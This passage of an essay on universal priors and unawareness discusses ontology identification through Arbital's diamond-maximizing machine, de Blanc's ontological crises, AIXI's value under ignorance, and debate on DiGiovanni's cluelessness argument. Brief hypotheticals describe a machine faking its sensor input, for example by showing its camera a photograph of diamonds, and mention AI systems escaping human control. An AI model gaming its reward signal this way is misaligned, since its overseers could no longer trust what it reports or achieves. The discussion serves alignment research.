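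An agent might also decide that its old language was a bad guide to the world and choose a new prior, as Macé and colleagues would allow. Solomonoff's theory allows starting with the new prior, since both are universal, but it gives no reason to prefer either one. Neth makes the same complaint about natural and gruesome machines. In people, a shortcut is often hard to tell from a change of prior, because nobody knows how long a description "synthetic" needed in their original language, or whether they had such a language.

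### When there is enough evidence

Defenders of the universal prior reply that a finite penalty cannot last. By the regret bound, lacking the concept adds at most 300 bits to an agent's loss, and a camera records far more than that in a second. But only observations that hypotheses with and without the concept predict differently can reduce the penalty, and most of the camera's bits are equally predictable either way.

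Suppose that without the concept the agent can only guess whether each stone will glow under ultraviolet light, so it assigns a probability of 1/2. With the concept, it is right a fixed proportion of the time and knows that proportion. The average evidence from each stone is then as follows.

| Correct with the concept | Evidence per stone | Stones needed for 300 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 100 percent | 1 bit | 300 |
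| 90 percent | 0.53 bits | About 565 |
| 60 percent | 0.029 bits | About 10,300 |
| 50 percent | None | No number is enough |

A large dealer might see 10,300 emeralds, but someone buying an engagement ring will not. So although both have the same prior and the same penalty, only the dealer can expect to overcome the penalty by looking at stones.

The green and grue hypotheses make the same predictions until 2030, so no emerald seen before then can favor one over the other. Suppose that on some universal machine "all emeralds are grue" takes 10 bits and "all emeralds are green" takes 60. The odds in favor of grue then remain $2^{50}$ to 1 until 2030, however many emeralds the agent sees, and its log loss will be about 50 bits when the first new emerald of that year turns out to be green. The machine may also have short names for versions of grue with later dates, but by the regret bound the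 agent will make at most 60 wrong predictions in all because of such hypotheses.

That is a good guarantee for an agent that can tolerate being wrong 60 times. It would not have helped Alice, who had to choose a policy before she had any evidence about the other driver. It also does not help an agent whose dogmatic prior makes it avoid the only actions that could show it was wrong.

People can learn most concepts more easily from a definition than by inspecting thousands of stones. Printed English carries roughly one bit per letter, so a 300-bit definition is about 60 words long. The person buying the ring can ask a jeweler what "synthetic" means and how to test for it, if some jeweler already knows.

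## A machine told to make diamonds: unnoticed actions, outcomes and values

Suppose programmers build a machine to produce as much diamond as it can. It has unlimited computing power and predicts all its sensor data as well as a universal prior allows. The programmers define the amount of diamond exactly, as the number of carbon atoms that share electrons with four other carbon atoms. To choose between two plans, the machine has to estimate how much diamond each would leave in the world.

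The article *Ontology identification problem*, from Arbital, a website that explained mathematics and AI safety, uses this example to show that prediction is not enough. An ontology here is the set of things that make up the world in a given model. The machine must find diamonds in whatever ontologies its hypotheses use.

### Finding the diamonds in a program

Each of the machine's hypotheses is a program that takes motor commands and predicts sensor data. The programmers know what a hypothesis's output means, because it has to match the signal from a camera, but they don't know what the rest of its memory means.

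For example, suppose each of eight boxes contains either diamond or graphite, the form of carbon in pencils. One program stores a 1 for each box of diamond and a 0 for each box of graphite. Another program stores the opposite digits and flips them before calculating what the camera will show. The two programs are almost equally short and make identical predictions, so no data can favor either. If five boxes contain diamond, the first program's memory holds five ones and the second's holds three. A machine that tried to maximize the number of ones would make diamond if it used the first program and graphite if it used the second.

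The programmers could show the machine a diamond and see which digits change, but *Ontology identification*, a tutorial on the same problem, points out that they would have to start again whenever the machine switched to a more efficient program. The best predictor might also have no particular digits that represent diamonds. In Arbital's most extreme example, a program predicts the camera data by simulating a universe where an advanced civilization evolves and then getting that civilization to make the predictions. To count diamonds, the programmers would have to find the civilization in the program's memory, work out what its members think, and hope that those members had estimated the amount of diamond in our world. As with the wrapped book, no general procedure can sort every program by what it represents.

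Rewarding the machine for seeing diamonds would avoid all this, but the machine could then earn a high reward by holding a photograph of diamonds in front of its camera.

### When atoms stop being basic

The programmers might instead allow only hypotheses they can read. In Arbital's example, the programmers know the physics of 1900, and every hypothesis is a simulation of a universe of indivisible atoms. Each carbon atom is represented by the number 6, followed by a list of the atoms bound to it. The machine can count diamond in any such universe by looking for sixes bound to four other sixes.

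Real atoms have nuclei and obey quantum mechanics, so none of these hypotheses describes our universe directly. Once the machine sees the results of nuclear experiments, its simplest remaining explanation is probably a universe of indivisible atoms containing an enormous computer that simulates quantum physics and sends the output to the camera. The machine would then try to make diamond in the universe outside that computer.

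Adding the correct physics to the prior does not help if the machine still counts only sixes. *Ontology identification* considers a machine of this kind, which assigns a utility of zero to any universe where it finds no sixes. Suppose that, given its evidence, the machine assigns all but one millionth of the probability to quantum physics and the rest to the enormous computer. One plan would produce a thousand tons of ordinary diamond. Another would produce no ordinary diamond but would add one ton in the universe outside the computer, if that universe exists. The machine values the first plan at 0 and the second at a millionth of a ton, so it chooses the second. It would make the same choice if it gave quantum physics a probability of zero, so the true hypothesis has no effect on what it does, even with almost all the probability.

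A sensible chemist would conclude that carbon atoms are atoms with six protons in the nucleus, and keep valuing the same diamonds. Arbital calls this *utility rebinding* and describes finding a general formula for it as an open problem.

### Translating an old goal into a new model

*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) presents a method for small models. Each model has a finite number of hidden states. When the agent issues a command, the model moves to a new state and produces a sensor reading. A matrix $T^x$ gives the chance that command $x$ leads from each state to each other state, and a matrix $A$ gives the chance of each reading in each state.

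The agent has a utility for each state of its old model and needs one for each state of its new model. De Blanc looks for a map $\phi$ that assigns to every new state $s$ a probability distribution over the old states $o$. The new utility is then an average of old ones:

$$U_{\text{new}}(s)=\sum_o \phi(o\mid s)\,U_{\text{old}}(o).$$

To find $\phi$, de Blanc pairs it with a map $\psi$ from the old states to the new. With a good pair, the agent can predict what a command does in the new model by translating its state into the old model, applying the command there and translating the result back. The same should work in the other direction, and the two models should predict the same sensor readings. With 0 for the old model and 1 for the new, the best pair minimizes the total mismatch

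$$\sum_x\Bigl[D\bigl(T_1^x\,\|\,\psi T_0^x\phi\bigr)+D\bigl(T_0^x\,\|\,\phi T_1^x\psi\bigr)\Bigr]+D\bigl(A_1\,\|\,A_0\phi\bigr)+D\bigl(A_0\,\|\,A_1\psi\bigr),$$

where $D$ measures how far one set of probability distributions is from another and equals zero if they match exactly.

De Blanc tried this on an agent in a corridor. The agent can step left or right, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or somewhere in between. It believes the corridor has four locations and wants to stand at the right end. Then it discovers there are five. A program started from random maps and improved them step by step. The best of ten runs produced the following translation.

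| New location | Old location |
|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 (left end) |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with a probability of about 1/2 each |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 (right end) |

The right end keeps its utility of 1 and every other location gets 0, as most people would expect. But if the agent had wanted to stand one step from the right end, in old location 3, new location 4 would get a utility of 1 and the middle of the corridor would get about 0.5. Whether the middle is really half as good depends on why the agent wanted to stand in old location 3, and the method does not take that reason into account.

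De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and intractable for large models. A model of only 40 yes-or-no facts has about a trillion states, so a map between two such models has about $10^{24}$ entries. The method also requires programmers who understand the first model well enough to write utilities for it.

A universal prior would need a translation for every program, including those with unlimited memory, which no finite-state model can represent. The method also ignores, by design, how a model labels its states. If the machine can't distinguish a box of diamond from a box of graphite by anything it does or senses, a map that swaps them has the same mismatch as one that doesn't.

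### AIXI and what its designers fix in advance

De Blanc notes that an agent can avoid these crises if its goal refers only to its percepts, as AIXI's does. Hutter introduced AIXI in 2000. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) sets out the definition. At each step $t$, the agent chooses an action $a_t$ and receives a percept $e_t$, which consists of an observation $o_t$ and a reward $r_t$. An environment $\nu$ is a semi-computable rule that gives the probability of each series of percepts, given the agent's actions up to that point. AIXI's prior is a mixture of all such environments:

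$$\xi(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t})=\sum_\nu 2^{-K(\nu)}\,\nu(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t}).$$

A policy $\pi$ specifies what to do after every possible history of actions and percepts. AIXI follows the policy with the highest expected total reward,

$$V(\pi)=\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\gamma_t\,\mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\xi}[r_t],$$

where the weights $\gamma_t$ discount later rewards so that the sum stays finite.

Suppose a left-hand lever always gives a reward of 0.5, while a right-hand lever always gives 1 in one environment and nothing in another. With one pull remaining, the agent should choose the right-hand lever only if the first environment has a probability above 1/2. With ten pulls remaining and no discounting, any probability above 1/11 is enough, because the agent can try the right-hand lever once and switch back if it gets nothing. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that AIXI balances exploring and collecting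 reward in this way without a special rule for it.

AIXI therefore considers every computable way that actions might lead to observations and rewards. But its prior does not cover different possible sets of actions and percepts, so somebody has to choose those sets before the agent starts. *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (2011) specifies a finite alphabet for each, and *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) notes that any finite choice will do.

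Decision theorists who study growing awareness let both lists change. Karni and Vierø, who proposed reverse Bayesianism, define a state of the world as an assignment of one consequence to every act. With two acts and two consequences, there are $2^2=4$ states. If the agent discovers a third act, there are $2^3=8$, because each old state splits in two. If she instead discovers a third consequence, there are $3^2=9$, the four old states and five new ones. AIXI's environments similarly assign probabilities of percepts to series of actions, but AIXI's awareness cannot grow in either way because neither list gets longer.

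### Actions and outcomes it might miss

AIXI still considers complicated actions. Suppose the diamond machine has 16 motor commands and issues ten a second. There are more than $10^{43{,}000}$ sequences it could issue in an hour, and some of them would build a press that turns graphite into diamond. AIXI compares policies that between them cover every sequence, so it would consider the ones that build the press, even if nobody had ever built one.

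A machine with limited time could type out any of these sequences and still be unaware of the press, just as an agent that can list all programs may never have thought of ciphers. The conservationist who overlooked chemical treatment could also perform every elementary act it required, since she could presumably have picked up a telephone and ordered the chemicals.

Foo and Schipper (2025) study games in which players can become aware of new actions during play. Such a player cannot choose a complete strategy at the start, whereas AIXI's policy already covers every history. If a technician attaches a robot arm that obeys typed messages, AIXI can control it with its old commands, and its prior already covers the arm. But if the arm responds only to a new, seventeenth command, none of AIXI's hypotheses assigns a probability to what that command would do. De Blanc, whose method has the same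 limit, leaves the replacement of sensors and motors to later work.

AIXI cannot miss an outcome that its sensors can register. If its camera produces images of a million bits, all $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ images are in its set of percepts, including pictures of things nobody has imagined. But the set of rewards is also finite. If the highest reward is 1, the programmers cannot tell the agent that some unexpected outcome is ten times better than anything they planned for. And if two outcomes lead to the same percepts forever, AIXI has no reason to prefer either, although its hypotheses may include programs that distinguish them.

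The end of an agent's percepts is the one outcome that no percept can indicate. In AIXI's environments, as in Solomonoff and Levin's hypotheses, the probabilities of the possible next percepts can add up to less than one. The missing probability is the chance that the percepts stop, and the theory must assign a value to that outcome.

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare two interpretations of the missing probability. If it is the chance that the agent dies, the agent keeps only the reward it has already received. If it reflects ignorance of what comes next, the agent can assume the worst continuation, which Wyeth and Hutter express using the Choquet integral.

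The choice can change what the agent does. In Wyeth and Hutter's example, a safe action always pays 1. A risky action pays 2, but has a 1/2 chance of ending the interaction before it pays. The discount weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Always playing safe is worth 1. If the missing probability means death, always taking the risk is worth

$$2\times\tfrac14+2\times\tfrac1{16}+2\times\tfrac1{64}+\cdots=\tfrac23,$$

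so the agent plays safe. If it means ignorance, even the worst continuation pays 1 at every step, because 1 is the smallest reward in this example. That adds another 2/3, for a total of 4/3, and the agent takes the risk. The two interpretations agree if 0 is a possible reward and no reward is negative. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the missing probability matches a real chance of death, and they acknowledge that ignorance doesn't in itself justify pessimism.

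### Utility without anything to recognize

Wyeth and Hutter's main result is that AIXI does not need rewards. They replace the sum of rewards with a utility function of the whole history of actions and percepts. They prove that a best policy exists if this function is continuous, which means roughly that what happens far enough in the future makes little difference. They show that some condition is necessary with the example of an agent that receives $1-1/t$ if it first presses a button at step $t$. No policy is best for this agent, because waiting one more step is always better but never pressing the button yields nothing.

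A defender of the containment claim can use this result to argue that an ideal agent has nothing left to recognize. Its utility function applies directly to histories, and its prior already gives a probability to every history. The defender can even accommodate goals about things that the agent never sees. Suppose the programmers have a model that gives the expected amount of diamond $D$ for each complete history $h$, and they use that amount as the utility of $h$. If a history ends with a sealed crate that has a 70 percent chance of holding ten tons of diamond and is otherwise empty, its utility is 7. Then for every policy,

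$$\sum_h P^{\pi}(h)\,\mathbb{E}[D\mid h]=\mathbb{E}^{\pi}[D],$$

so as long as the model is right, the policy with the highest expected utility is also the one that produces the most diamond.

This is a good answer to the complaint that such an agent can care only about its own sensors. But the programmers now have to supply $\mathbb{E}[D\mid h]$, the expected amount of diamond given the history $h$. The universal mixture gives the probability of each history, and the programmers can get this expectation from it only by identifying what represents diamond in its programs.

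The programmers must therefore solve the recognition problem themselves in advance, even for histories that include discoveries nobody has made. A utility function based on the physics of 1900 will assign the wrong values to histories in which the machine discovers atomic nuclei. The machine cannot correct this by learning better physics, because learning changes the probabilities it assigns to histories but not their utilities.

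A simpler utility function, such as the number of diamonds the camera shows, brings back the problem of the photograph. Since histories include actions, the programmers can assign low utility to any history in which the machine covers its lens. But they also have to think of every other way the machine could fake a diamond, so any unawareness that matters is now the programmers' rather than the machine's.

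One commenter on Arbital's page thinks the diamond example makes the problem look harder than it is, because it leads people to write a model of the world by hand and point to the carbon in it. The commenter would instead define goals through perceptions, as people do when they learn a language. The process that taught the machine what a programmer is could then identify programmers again after a change in physics. The history of chemistry fits this view, since chemists kept using the word "diamond" for the same stones after physicists discovered the nucleus. But nobody has specified that process for a machine, and the commenter agrees that getting an agent to care about things in the world is a real problem.

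Arbital suggests a "transparent" prior as a compromise. Its hypotheses can still fit any data, but they must specify what causes what. The machine could then look for whatever causes pictures of diamonds. This might still fail, because a hypothesis about causes can describe a computer that runs some other, unreadable program.

### A distinction that matters to its values

Suppose the programmers succeed in making the machine count carbon atoms correctly. It then learns that some of them, called carbon-14, have eight neutrons instead of the usual six. *Ontology identification* asks whether a diamond made of carbon-14 should count. Predicting everything about such a diamond, including how fast it decays, may not help the machine answer this. People who value persons face the same question about chimpanzees, whose brains have many but not all of the parts that human brains have.

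An agent like AIXI has a utility function that already covers every history, so it never has to work out how to value one. An agent that values diamonds or persons can predict perfectly and still be unaware of a distinction that matters to its values. A universal prior gives a definite weight to every program that simulates a carbon-14 diamond, but that weight has no bearing on how much the diamond is worth.

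DiGiovanni argued in a series of essays in 2025 that a similar gap undermines attempts to do what is best for everyone, however distant in space and time. People who attempt this have thought of only some possible futures, and those only in outline. The hypothesis "benevolent people shape the distant future", for example, covers many possible worlds that differ enormously in value. DiGiovanni therefore evaluates a strategy using a set of probability distributions over more detailed versions of each hypothesis, and considers one strategy better than another only if the first has a higher expected value under every distribution in the set.

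DiGiovanni's example is research on keeping AI systems under human control. Suppose it changes the chances of four kinds of future as follows.

| Future shaped by | Change in probability | Value |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems that escaped control | −0.020 | 0.7 |
| Benevolent people | +0.010 | 2.0 |
| Malevolent people | +0.001 | −0.2 |
| Anything else | +0.009 | 0 |

Multiplying each change by its value and adding the results gives +0.0058, so the research looks worthwhile. But if a future shaped by benevolent people is worth 0.2 instead of 2.0, the total is −0.0122. DiGiovanni thinks both values are plausible and any choice between them is arbitrary, and concludes that the research is neither better nor worse than doing nothing.

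Once somebody has chosen a universal machine, a universal prior gives every detailed version of a hypothesis a definite weight, so one probability distribution could replace the set. But somebody still has to specify how good each version is, so an agent could have exact probabilities but only vague values.

EA Forum's *Cluelessness Critiques Week* (2026) brought together about thirty replies to DiGiovanni. Three judges, including DiGiovanni, gave first prize to the philosopher Elliott Thornley, who argues that DiGiovanni's rule still excludes many choices. Suppose one plan yields 100 tons of diamond if a certain claim is true, another yields 100 tons if it is false, and a third yields 40 tons either way. Suppose also that the claim's probability can be narrowed only to between 0.1 and 0.9. Neither of the first two plans beats the third at every probability in that range, since each yields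 only 10 tons on average at one end of it. But tossing a fair coin to choose between the first two yields 50 tons on average, whatever the probability is. The coin toss is better than the third plan under every distribution, so DiGiovanni's rule excludes the third plan.

Thornley thinks many real options are like the third plan, and recommends choosing an option that is better than all the others under at least one distribution. Jesse Clifton, another judge, objected that such an option can look terrible under the other distributions, and pointed out that once the coin has landed, the agent no longer has a reason to prefer the plan it picked to the 40 tons. These objections seem fair, but they don't refute Thornley's narrower point that vague values can still rule some options out.

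Ben West, in another reply on the EA Forum, treats unawareness as unfinished computation. Suppose an agent estimates that one act is better than another by $v$, it cannot predict the direction in which further thought will move this estimate, and it expects the total squared movement to be $R$. The chance that unlimited thought would reverse its preference is then at most

$$\frac{1}{1+v^2/R},$$

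which is 1 in 10 if $v$ is three times the square root of $R$. To estimate $R$, West assumes that people tend to think of the most important considerations first, at least by their own standards.

This could work well for a chess player, because the rules of chess determine which positions are wins. The diamond machine could likewise use further computation to find out how much carbon-14 each plan would produce. But it could work out whether that carbon counts as diamond only if its programmers had already given it a way to decide.
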